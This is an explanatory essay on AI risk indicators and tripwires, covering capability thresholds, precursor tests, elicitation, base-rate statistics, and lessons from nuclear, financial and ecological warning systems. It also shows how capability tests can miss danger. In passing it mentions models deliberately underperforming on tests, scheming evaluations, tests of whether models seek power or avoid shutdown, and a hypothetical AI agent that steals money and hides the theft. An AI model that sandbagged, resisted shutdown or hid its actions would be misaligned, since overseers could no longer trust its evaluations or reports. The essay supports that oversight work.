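# Revising AI Risk Indicators: Which Warning Signs Predict, and How Tripwires Should Change

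## What risk indicators and tripwires are, and how they are scored

In AI safety, a risk indicator is a quantity that people measure because they believe it bears on a danger they cannot measure directly. For example, it would be unsafe to find out by experiment whether a language model would help a terrorist make a biological weapon, but anyone with access to the model can test it on laboratory biology and use its score as an indicator. Other indicators include the amount of computation used to train a model, the length of the programming tasks it can finish, and the pace of a company's research once its staff work alongside AI.

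Developers depend on such measurements because a model's abilities come from training and are not programmed individually. Developers learn what a model can do by testing it, and testing sometimes misses abilities, as Barnett and Thiergart point out in *Declare and Justify* (2024). Since 2023, several companies have therefore specified in advance which findings would require them to take precautions.

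### From indicator to tripwire

In an invented example, a developer writes 200 questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong and asks its newest model to find the fault in each case. The biologists it consults judge that a model good enough to coach a beginner through making a weapon would get at least 80% right. The model's score is the indicator, and 80% is a threshold, meaning the value (or sometimes the description in words) at which people judge that an indicator has reached a new level of concern.

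Precautions take months to build, so the developer also sets an early-warning threshold of 60%. It promises that once a model scores 60%, it will start moving the model's weights into much stronger security, and will finish before any model reaches 80%. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model anywhere and undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. A tripwire is a threshold paired with a precaution promised in advance. A safety framework is the published document in which a developer states its thresholds and the precautions tied to them.

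The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) states the promise in general form: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. Part of the appeal is political. People who expect dangerous capabilities next year and people who never expect them can both agree to this promise, since the sceptics think it will require little of them beyond testing.

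Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its "critical capability level" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in words rather than by a test score. A model reaches the level when it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the tools they had before. For models at that level, the company recommends a grade of security adapted from a scale by RAND, an American research institute. The framework also has lower "alert thresholds" to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

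When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google DeepMind studies how close it has come to the critical level. Crossing the threshold does not by itself trigger the stronger security. If the company finds the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant, its response may include updating the alert threshold. This is much looser than the invented developer's promise, under which a score of 60% is enough to trigger the stronger security.

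Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. Most of the twelve don't rely heavily on benchmark scores, though xAI and Magic do. A framework can also have several tripwires of different strength. In the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that METR excerpted, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, while a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

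### Compute, capability and risk

The invented developer set its threshold on a capability, something the model can do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, also describe thresholds on compute and on risk itself.

A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations in a class that may pose "systemic risk" and carries extra duties. Developers can forecast this number early, which they can't do with any test score. But it doesn't show what the model has learned to do, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

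A risk threshold directly limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. Older industries have such limits. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A risk threshold for AI might forbid a developer to raise the probability of a stated amount of cybercrime damage by more than a stated number of percentage points.

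Compute is a rough guide to capability, and capability is a rough guide to risk, since harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society has prepared. Quantities more closely tied to risk are harder to measure.

In principle, risk thresholds are the best of the three. They use the same units for different dangers, so a company can hold biology and hacking to one standard, whereas capability thresholds set separately may tolerate far more risk in one field than in the other. Companies don't rely on risk thresholds because nobody can estimate the inputs precisely enough. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a regulator will accept one additional successful attack per thousand years, and analysts believe that ten groups a year would attempt one. A model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 10,000. If the true number of groups is a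 hundred, the limit falls to 1 in 100,000. Nobody knows the number of groups to within a factor of ten or can measure a change of 1 in 10,000 in a group's chance of success.

Koessler and colleagues give three general reasons why risk is hard to estimate reliably. Past incidents are few, so estimates rest on modelling and expert judgement. The necessary knowledge is split between governments, which have intelligence about attackers, and companies, which know the models. Companies that must stay below a risk limit also have a motive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk limits to help decide where to set capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on those thresholds. Companies had already settled on capability thresholds by then, and nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison contain them. Lawmakers have followed. California's Senate Bill 53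 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

Google DeepMind's wording blurs the distinction between risk and capability thresholds by using the language of risk, "additional expected harm at severe scale", in a capability threshold. It gives no number for "severe" or "additional", so the company's assessors have to judge each case.

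### What a precursor test takes for granted

The invented quiz is a precursor test: it examines an ability that experts think a model needs for the dangerous ability and expect to appear earlier. No developer tests the dangerous ability itself. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) names the two premises behind this practice: that a model which does not show an ability under test probably cannot do harm with it, and that evaluators will see precursor abilities before dangerous ones develop.

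The premise about harm is that every way of doing the dangerous thing requires the skill on the test, so a model that fails the test can't do it. A single exception makes this premise false. Suppose a model is mediocre at finding faults in written accounts of experiments but so good at operating an automated laboratory that the beginner no longer needs a coach. It scores 45% on the quiz and is still dangerous. The premise about timing fails too, because a model that takes another route need not pass 60% before it becomes dangerous. This particular route has been foreseen (OpenAI describes something like it in its Critical level for biology), and a developer can write a test for any route it has thought of, but the problem remains for routes it hasn't.

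Even when experts correctly identify the routes to a dangerous ability, a precursor may not appear early enough to give warning. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can happen. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability may be smaller than expected, so that a model gains both between one round of tests and the next. Or there may be no gap, because a third factor, perhaps a better training method, produces both at once.

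Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that regulation should halt development where a developer cannot justify its assumptions. Their argument is that nobody has demonstrated these assumptions, which does not establish that precursors usually fail to appear. In *Declare and Justify* they grant that the order in which some capabilities appear is fairly predictable, since a model will likely manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. They also think evaluators might justify the premise about harm where the danger is human misuse, provided the evaluators understand the routes to harm as well as the attackers do. They see no way at present to justify it for a system acting on its own, which might find routes that no human would.

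### How hard the testers tried

A model may also score low because the testers did not bring out its full ability. Elicitation is the work of bringing out that ability through better instructions, extra training on the task, more attempts, and "scaffolding", which is software that gives the model tools and breaks the work into steps.

New scaffolding can greatly raise a model's score. Barnett and Thiergart report that in one set of cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of memory flaw. When another team put the same model inside new scaffolding, it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it had several tries. A developer with a threshold at 50% would have called the same model safe under the original set-up and dangerous under the new one.

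A test result is a lower bound on what a model can do under the conditions of the test. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may not have managed to draw it out, which is called elicitation. This uncertainty may be tolerable for misuse, because testers need only get more out of the model than attackers would, and they can give themselves advantages, such as a version of the model without its training to refuse. It is a bigger problem when the model might deliberately do badly on the test. Only seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared include a commitment on elicitation.

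Scores can also be too high. If a model's training data included the test questions or similar ones, a high score reflects memory. Test designers therefore try to keep both questions and answers off the public web.

### Cheap tests and costly ones

Tests also differ in how closely they resemble a real attack. Carnegie Endowment's primer describes an ideal experiment that would give determined people without expertise a modest budget, basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody will run this experiment. In a less realistic test, volunteers attempt the hardest parts of the work in a laboratory with a harmless substitute for the pathogen. In a still less realistic one, a human expert plays a future model and advises beginners by text message, which shows where advice helps most and supplies material for quicker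 tests. The least realistic tests are question-and-answer quizzes, which made up most of the testing in 2024.

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) calls the most expensive tests "limit evals". These are the hardest tests of the relevant ability that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. One example tests whether a model can guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Passing would not prove that the model is dangerous, since a controlled exercise differs from real conditions. But the developer would have no practical way to check further, so Karnofsky argues that it should assume a strong possibility that the model has the ability and act accordingly.

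Easy tests are informative mainly when a model fails them. A model that cannot answer questions about laboratory work will presumably fail to guide anyone through it, so a low score can stand in for a failed limit eval. As models improve, they pass the easy tests, which in Karnofsky's view then offer neither reassurance nor a clear sign of danger. Developers respond by moving to more demanding tests. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes a sequence that starts by comparing a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model already judged safe. If the comparison does not show that the new model is safe, testers check whether it removes a specific bottleneck, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. After that, they may simulate a large part of the attack with and without the model.

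Karnofsky discusses where to set tripwires, and he uses the word for the dangerous ability alone, stating the precaution separately. He asks that a candidate have a plausible path to harm, very high potential damage (a real chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion), a description precise enough to build a limit eval from, and some prospect of arriving soon. He also asks that the precautions be difficult, because if an easy measure would remove the risk, a developer should take it now and needs no tripwire.

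Six abilities come through:

- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon;
- raising the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state to the standard of top experts;
- raising such a state's cyber operations to the level of the leading intelligence services;
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software vulnerabilities;
- making professional persuasion far cheaper for each person persuaded;
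- automating AI research, or dramatically accelerating it.

Karnofsky calls the list a sketch, and none of the threats on it had yet received an in-depth public analysis. He rates the evidence of very high damage as weaker for the two cyber entries than for some of the others. He also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The sketch is most useful for its requirement that anyone proposing a tripwire describe the test that would show a model had crossed it.

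### Scoring a warning sign

To score an indicator, one must first decide which event it should warn of. For the invented developer, suppose the event is that a model can actually coach a beginner to a working weapon, and that a score of 60% or more counts as a warning. A hit is a warning followed by the event, a miss is an event without a warning, and a false alarm is a warning without the event. A developer that issues a warning for every model will catch every event, so hits are informative only when false alarms are counted too.

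The likelihood ratio combines the two. It is how many times more probable the signal is if the danger is present than if it is not. If the quiz raises the alarm for 90% of the models that have the dangerous ability and for 10% of those that lack it, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.10 = 9. An alarm with that ratio is evidence that a model has the ability, but not proof.

It is nothing of the kind if the danger is rare. Suppose that 1% of models have the ability, and imagine testing 10,000 of them:

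| | Ability present | Ability absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 (hits) | 990 (false alarms) | 1,080 |
| No alarm | 10 (misses) | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,080 alarms, 90 are true, which is about 8%. Most alarms are false because there are so many harmless models that even a tenth of them outnumber all the dangerous ones. The same result follows from the rule that the odds after the signal equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 9 gives odds of 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of one in twelve.

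The alarm still raised the probability from 1% to 8%. Whether 8% justifies stronger security depends on how much the security costs and how much harm a theft would do. The absence of an alarm is also informative, since only 10 of the 8,920 models without one are dangerous, about 0.1%.

The starting probability matters as much as the quality of the test. If experts already put the chance that a new model has the ability at 10%, the same alarm raises it to 50%. The same score can therefore imply a higher probability when models are generally stronger, and a developer that interprets it as it did two years earlier will underestimate the chance that the model has the ability.

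Moving the alarm threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Suppose the developer lowers it from 60% to 40%, and the quiz now catches 99% of the dangerous models but also flags 40% of the harmless ones. The likelihood ratio drops to about 2.5, and only about 2% of alarms are true. But of the 5,941 models that raise no alarm, only one is dangerous. This is the statistical case for cheap tests set well short of the dangerous level of capability. They are poor at establishing that a model is dangerous but can be good at clearing one, so the sensible response to an alarm is a more expensive test. If that test has a likelihood ratio of 9, a second alarm raises the probability that the model is dangerous from 2% to about 18%.

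Multiplying in this way is valid only if the two tests fail for unrelated reasons. Two biology quizzes from one team with the same scaffolding don't meet that condition, because whatever made one miss the ability, such as weak elicitation or a route nobody thought of, will probably make the other miss it too. Two negative results are then only slightly stronger evidence than one. The rates in these examples are also assumed, and there is no record from which to estimate them for a catastrophe that has never happened.

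A hit can also come too late to be useful. Lead time is the time between a warning and the event it warns of, and it has to be long enough for the developer to prepare. Suppose scores on the quiz rise by two points a month, so that models take ten months to go from 60% to the dangerous 80%. The developer tests every four months. In the worst case, a model crosses 60% the day after a test, and six months remain when the developer finds out. If the stronger security takes eight months to build, the weights are exposed for two months even though the tripwire worked. Testing every two months or lowering the early-warning threshold to 56% would give the developer the eight months it needs. If progress doubled to four points a month, the original testing schedule and threshold would leave only one month.

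When Google DeepMind (2024) announced its first framework, it committed to running its early-warning tests often enough to be alerted before a model reached a critical level. In the 2026 version, the company adds that it may test more often, or adjust the alert thresholds, if the rate of progress suggests that its safety buffer is no longer adequate.

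## Why warning signs of rare disasters are hard to validate

A developer who wanted to replace the invented quiz's assumed error rates with real ones would need a record of cases with and without the danger, including whether the signal appeared in each. Engineers, economists and ecologists have longer records of rare disasters, and their attempts to validate warning signs show how validation can go wrong even with data.

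### What small numbers allow

Suppose a company has run an AI agent on 300 jobs without a serious accident. The true accident rate could still be about 1% per job. At that rate, the chance of 300 clean jobs in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5%, which is not low enough to rule the rate out by the usual statistical standard.

By the statistical rule of three, after n independent trials without an event, the 95% upper bound on the event's rate is about 3/n. The bound is the rate p at which a clean record would have a 5% chance, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, so p is about 3/n. If a company tests an AI agent on 300 jobs without an accident, the upper bound on the accident rate is about 1%. That record is compatible with about 10,000 accidents if customers then run a million jobs. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the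 company would need about 30,000 jobs without an accident.

Hits are just as scarce. If a warning sign had a true hit rate of only 55%, the probability that it would precede all of five disasters would be 0.55^5, again about 5%. Five hits out of five therefore support only the claim that the hit rate is above 55% (a one-sided 95% bound). Showing that the rate is above 90% would take 29 hits in a row.

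Five hits also provide no information about the false-alarm rate. If analysts check 20 comparable periods without a disaster and find the sign in none of them, the false-alarm rate could still be 14%. Using the pessimistic estimates for both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, the likelihood ratio is 0.55 / 0.14, or about 4. A sign with a perfect record would then raise a 1% probability of disaster to only 4%.

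All of this assumes that the analysts picked the sign before they looked at the disasters. If they tried 20 unrelated signs, each present at random half the time, any one sign would have a 1 in 32 chance of preceding all five disasters by luck. The chance that at least one of the 20 would is 47%.

### Four reasons the record misleads

Larger samples would narrow these bounds. They would not cure four other problems, which distort the record itself.

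**A precaution that works prevents the disaster that would have confirmed the warning.** Suppose that 12 models would each cause a disaster without intervention. A warning sign flags ten of them, along with ten harmless models. The developer takes precautions after every warning and prevents eight of the ten disasters. The record then shows 20 warnings and four disasters, two of which came without a warning. An outsider would conclude that the sign flagged 50% of the dangerous models and that 18 of the 20 warnings were false. The sign actually flagged 83% of the dangerous models, and only ten warnings were false. Ignoring a random half of the warnings would show how accurate they are, but no responsible developer would do that. Investigators can instead look for evidence that a precaution had something to stop, such as a failed attempt to steal the model.

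**The system changes between observations.** The rule of three assumes that every trial had the same chance of going wrong. If only 30 of the company's 300 jobs used its current model, those 30 alone are consistent with an accident rate as high as about 10%. The other 270 count as evidence only to the extent that someone can argue the old model resembled the new one. A developer that replaces its models every few months, and gives them new tools in between, repeatedly makes its earlier trials less relevant.

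**Investigators mostly study projects that ended in disaster.** After an accident, they search the files and usually find something that looks like a warning, such as a complaint from an engineer. If engineers also complain on 80% of projects that end well, the likelihood ratio is at most 1.25, even if they complained before all five accidents under study. Complaints can still look like an excellent predictor, because investigators rarely open the files of successful projects.

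**A measure becomes less informative when it becomes a target.** This is Goodhart's law. If a tripwire is set at a quiz score of 60%, the developer has an incentive to keep its model below that. Removing dangerous biology from the training data would lower both the score and the ability, but training the model to refuse questions that resemble the quiz would lower the score and leave most of the ability in place. Suppose the refusals halve the quiz's hit rate from 90% to 45%, while the false-alarm rate stays at 10%. If one model in ten is dangerous, the share of dangerous models among those that raise no alarm rises from about 1% to about 6%, but a regulator using the old error rates would still estimate 1%.

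### Nuclear power: learning from near misses

Reactors suffer many equipment failures for every accident that damages the core, so regulators can learn from the failures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The programme's first major report, in 1982, covered the years 1969 to 1979.

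The programme's staff look for events that would have led to inadequate cooling and possibly severe core damage if further equipment had failed. They map the failures that occurred onto the accident sequences in a risk model of the plant (NRC, 1999). They then use the model to calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed.

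In a hypothetical example, a storm cuts a nuclear plant off from the grid, and one of its two backup diesel generators fails to start. The other works, and nothing worse happens. The core would have been damaged only if the second generator had also failed (probability 0.05), a steam-driven pump had then failed (0.02), and the operators had not restored power in time (0.1). Multiplying these probabilities gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage.

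If equipment was out of service but no such emergency occurred, the staff calculate how much the probability of core damage increased over that time. The NRC classes an event as a precursor if either figure reaches 1 in a million and as a "significant precursor" if either reaches 1 in 1,000. The storm in the example would be a precursor but not a significant one.

This design deals well with two of the obstacles. A near miss stays in the record even though a safeguard stopped it, so successful precautions don't erase the evidence. The staff also review operating experience in general, so they don't depend on a handful of famous accidents.

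Changes to the plants are harder to handle. When the NRC circulated a draft report in 1996 on precursors from 1982 and 1983, it noted that later changes in design and procedures might have made such events much less likely, or even impossible. The risk models can also be out of date, and a model that omits a working backup makes an event look more dangerous than it was. The NRC's *Transmittal of Preliminary ASP Analysis of Palo Verde 2 Event*, a letter about an event in Arizona in March 1993, acknowledges that the basic models did not yet include some safety equipment and recovery procedures that operators had recently added.

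The NRC also has a target for significant precursors. Its 1999 strategic plan set a limit of one a year, and the agency later lowered the limit to zero. The NRC therefore measures its own performance partly by a count that depends on its own calculations. This is a reason to watch events calculated at just under the 1 in 1,000 threshold, but it isn't evidence that anyone has adjusted a figure to meet the target.

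The larger difficulty is that near misses can't show whether the conditional probabilities are right. Suppose the programme has recorded 100 precursors and given each a 1 in 10,000 probability of leading to core damage. The expected number of core-damage accidents is then 0.01, and none has occurred. But by the reasoning behind the rule of three, zero accidents rules out only an expected number above about three. The probabilities could all be 300 times too low and still be consistent with the record. The programme can still test whether the failures that occur are the ones engineers expected from the models, and the NRC accordingly lists among its aims a "partial check" on the main accident scenarios in its risk assessments.

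AI developers also have near misses, including the security incidents of 2026. They lack an agreed model that gives a probability for each step from such an incident to a catastrophe, so they can count the incidents but have no comparable way to weigh them.

### Currency crises: a test on new data

Economists have more disasters to study. The 23 countries in one data set had about 70 currency crises between 1970 and 1995. A currency crisis is a sudden collapse in a currency's value, or a rapid loss of the central bank's foreign reserves as it defends the currency.

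Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, proposed an early-warning system that closely resembles the thresholds in AI safety frameworks. They tracked 15 monthly indicators, such as exports, bank deposits and the gap between the exchange rate and its long-run trend. When an indicator crosses its threshold, that counts as a warning of a crisis within 24 months.

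The thresholds are percentiles of each country's own history. If the threshold for credit growth is the 80th percentile, the signal comes on whenever a country's credit growth is in the highest fifth of its record. For each indicator, the economists chose the percentile with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio, which is the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate. This is the inverse of the likelihood ratio, so a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.25 means that the signal is four times as likely before a crisis as at other times.

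In 1997 crises struck Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia and South Korea. In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, Berg and Pattillo (1999) examined how much warning this system and two rival models would have given at the end of 1996. They refitted each model to the data available before the crises, then compared its forecasts with what happened. This is an out-of-sample test, which checks a model against events that weren't used to build it.

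On the older data, the exchange-rate indicator did best, with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.25. Eight of the 15 original indicators had ratios below 1, which means they carried some information. The designers had found 12 informative ones in a different set of countries and years. Growth in bank deposits had a ratio of 1.63, so its warnings were more common in quiet times than before crises.

For the test itself, Berg and Pattillo used a combined index that gives more weight to the less noisy indicators and translates the result into a probability of crisis. They counted an alarm whenever that probability exceeded 25%. The unit is one country in one month, from May 1995 to December 1997:

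| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 31 | 52 | 83 |
| No alarm | 91 | 286 | 377 |
| Total | 122 | 338 | 460 |

The system raised the alarm in 25% of the months that preceded a crisis, and 63% of its alarms were false. A crisis followed 37% of alarms and 24% of months without an alarm, so the forecasts were better than guessing. The likelihood ratio was about 1.7. With the cut-off at 50%, only one alarm in six was false, but the system raised the alarm in 4% of the pre-crisis months. The sample is effectively smaller than 122 months, because many of them are successive months before the same crisis.

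Before the crises, the system rated Thailand and Indonesia among the safer countries, with crisis probabilities below 17% throughout 1996. Brazil and the Philippines were consistently above 30%. Its ranking of all 23 countries still explained 28% of the variation in how severely they suffered, much more than either rival did.

One rival model, by Sachs, Tornell and Velasco, explained 69% of the variation across 20 countries in the crises of 1994–95, the episode it was built to explain. No version that Berg and Pattillo tried explained more than 5% of the variation in 1997. Tornell later published a slightly modified version that "predicted" 1997 well from the 1995 data, but he designed it after 1997. Small changes in how a variable was measured had turned failure into success, and a modeller who already knows the outcome can choose the measure that fits without meaning to cheat. The other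 rival, by Frankel and Rose, used annual data and counted a crisis only if a currency lost at least a quarter of its value over the year. By that definition, no country in the sample had a crisis in 1997, because the devaluations came too late in the year.

All four obstacles appear in this record. Berg and Pattillo point out that governments and lenders may react to a signal and avoid the crisis, so a successful warning system might stop working once it is published. A signal can also cause a crisis that would not otherwise have happened, if investors who watch a particular number panic when it moves. The causes of crises also seem to have changed, since many analysts blamed the Asian ones on weak banking supervision and poor corporate governance, for which the models had little data. Updating the thresholds takes time too. A user in April 1997 could set them only with data up to April 1995,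 because nobody yet knew whether crises would follow the signals of the past two years.

Later evaluations of such systems were also mixed. Edison's *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* found that an extended version of the signals method anticipated some of the 1997–98 crises fairly well but had several weaknesses. Staff at the International Monetary Fund began tracking several models in 1999, and Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo (2005) reviewed the results in *Assessing Early Warning Systems*. One model with a long horizon beat guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores. The evidence on a second was unclear, and two short-horizon models from the private sector generally did poorly.

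### Ecology: selecting the collapses

Ecologists expect a lake or fish stock to recover more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches a tipping point. Its fluctuations should therefore grow (higher variance), and each measurement should resemble the previous one more closely (higher autocorrelation). Researchers tested this idea by looking for these warning signs in the years before known collapses.

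Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, showed that selecting cases because they ended in collapse can produce false warnings. They simulated populations that could collapse only by chance, with no approaching tipping point to detect. In the runs that ended in collapse, they found warnings more often than the tests' normal false-alarm rate would allow. A population that dies out by chance first has to drift far from its usual level, and that drift can raise both variance and autocorrelation, the usual indicators.

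The fallacy in the title comes from the courtroom. A prosecutor argues that because a blood match would be very unlikely if the defendant were innocent, the defendant is very unlikely to be innocent. But in a large city, several innocent people may match. Similarly, the share of collapses that had a warning is not the same as the share of warnings that end in collapse. Boettiger and Hastings note that experiments with replicates avoid the problem because the researcher follows every copy of the system from the start, including those that survive.

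In *Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?*, Burthe and colleagues (2016) looked for both turning points and warnings in a broader sample of real data, 126 long-term series on the abundance of 55 groups of marine and freshwater organisms. With variance as the indicator, they found 170 cases with a turning point, a warning or both. Only 16 (9%) were hits, while 38% were misses and 53% were false alarms. Autocorrelation did slightly better, with 19 hits among 152 cases.

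These shares imply that variance gave a warning before about one turning point in five, and that about 15% of its warnings came before a turning point. The 170 cases can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio because they leave out periods with neither a warning nor a turning point. The result also doesn't clearly refute the theory, which predicts a warning only before certain kinds of tipping point. Some of the turning points may have had other causes, such as a sudden change in fishing. But a manager who has only the abundance data can't tell in advance which kind of turning point is coming, so in practice the indicator would still miss most of them.

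### A model of how capability tests miss a danger

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) tries to work out theoretically how often a set of tests would fail to detect that an AI model had crossed a threshold. It places every danger on a single scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in its examples. Nobody can observe a model's true level, so evaluators run tests aimed at different levels and use the highest level at which a test detects a danger as their estimate.

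The quality of the testing enters through a "test sensitivity" r(y), the rate at which tests aimed at level y detect the danger when it is there. If the true level is y_t and the threshold is y*, the probability of missing the crossing is

exp( −∫ r(u) du ), with the integral running from y* to y_t.

Evaluators have a chance to notice the crossing at every level between the threshold and the model's true level, so they are less likely to miss it as the model moves further past the threshold. With the threshold at 5 and a constant sensitivity of 0.5, a model that has reached 10 goes undetected with probability exp(−0.5 × 5), or about 8%. If danger rises by one unit per time step, evaluators who detect the crossing are 1.5 steps late on average. Quadrupling the sensitivity reduces the expected delay to 0.5 steps.

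The results change a lot if tests for the higher levels are poor. Suppose sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody funded harder tests. The weaker set of tests then has a miss probability of exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or about 41%. The stronger set still misses only about 9%, because it has a good chance of catching the model between levels 5 and 6. If the threshold lies well above the level where good testing stops, both sets miss more than 80% of crossings.

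Bova and colleagues recommend that evaluators split their testing budget between the current level of danger and the threshold. If they test only around the current level, their estimates will fall further behind as models improve. Evaluators who test only for the threshold can't see models approaching it and may have no precautions ready when one reaches it. In a simulation of competition between developers, early investment in tests makes the estimates look accurate for a while. Then investment dwindles, models advance beyond what the tests cover, and the error rises sharply just past the threshold.

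The formula depends on three strong assumptions: all dangers fall in one order of severity, tests never give false alarms, and failing the harder tests gives no information about whether the model will pass an easier one. The last assumption matters most. It fails when tests share a blind spot, as two biology quizzes from one team probably would, and the formula then underestimates the probability of a miss.

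Bova and colleagues did not check their model against any real set of tests. They considered evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which looks for scheming (an AI system's covert pursuit of goals its developers or users did not give it), but could not infer sensitivities from the published results. To estimate a sensitivity, evaluators would need AI models they already know to be dangerous, and the record that would identify such models is missing. Bova and colleagues say their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and they expect existing indicators to become less useful as developers suppress the behaviour that tests detect and AI models learn to underperform. For now, the delays and miss rates only illustrate how gaps in testing could matter.

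### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem behind the rule of three. A developer may test a few hundred or a few thousand requests before release, while users send billions a day. Even if no test request produces a dangerous answer, the developer still has to judge whether some later request will.

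In this method, developed mostly by researchers at Anthropic, Jones and colleagues measure the probability that each test request produces the unwanted behaviour. They call this the "elicitation probability", using "elicitation" more narrowly than in its general sense of bringing out a model's abilities. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request that it refuses today may succeed on the thousandth attempt. Two requests may both fail in a single trial even though one has a probability of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a billion. Measuring these probabilities shows how close the model is to producing the behaviour, which a yes-or-no result does not.

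They then look at the most dangerous requests in the test set and ask how the worst case grows with the number of requests. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, suggests that if p is the probability for the worst request among n, then −log p should fall by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold.

Suppose the worst of 100 requests succeeds with probability 10^-8 and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10^-4. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in requests, the worst of 10,000 will succeed with probability 10^-2 and the worst of 100,000 with probability 10^-1. In practice, the researchers score each request by −log(−log p), where p is its probability of success, then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

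The total risk can be high even if each request is unlikely to produce a dangerous answer. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 63%.

This method has been tested substantially, unlike Bova and colleagues' model. Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted their line on 100 to 1,000 of these and forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training. In most of these experiments, they measured danger as the model's probability of producing one fixed sentence of harmful instructions, which takes little computation.

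The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. The average error across all settings was still about 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 powers of ten for a simpler statistical method. The new method also underestimated the risk less often (34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one), which matters because an underestimate is the more dangerous mistake when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

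A smaller experiment came closer to real use. The researchers sampled up to 500 complete answers per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale word. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. They also tested whether instructions about the model's role would lead it to seek power or avoid being shut down. The method's average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.12 for the simpler method. On questions where no instruction in the test set had led the model to give the bad answer, which is where a developer would need the forecast, the errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18 respectively. The questions were also synthetic and multiple-choice, and a model may act differently when it can choose its own actions.

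The method depends on the assumption that test requests and real ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues drew both sets from the same pool, so they tested whether the forecast holds for more requests, but not for different kinds of requests. An attacker who learns from each refusal and rewrites the request breaks the assumption. They also did not check beyond about three orders of magnitude, because producing billions of requests for comparison would cost too much. They suggest running the forecast continuously on live traffic, where the requests are real and the developer can update the forecast as usage changes, but they have not tried it.

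## Choosing indicators by asking forecasters

Researchers have no catastrophe to check an indicator against, but they can ask people what they would conclude if it reached its threshold. The answers can show which events people would accept as evidence and how far each event would change their minds, but not whether the indicator predicts anything.

### Value of information

In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe this century. One possible indicator is that by 2030 an AI agent steals money and hides the theft from its developer. She gives this a 20% chance, and if it happened she would raise her probability of catastrophe to 15%.

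Her probability if the theft doesn't happen follows from those three numbers, because her probabilities under the two outcomes, weighted by the chance of each, have to average 5%. The theft contributes 0.2 × 15%, or 3 percentage points. The remaining 2 points must come from the case without a theft, so her probability in that case is 2% / 0.8 = 2.5%. Her estimate therefore has a 20% chance of rising 10 points and an 80% chance of falling 2.5 points, an average move of 4 points.

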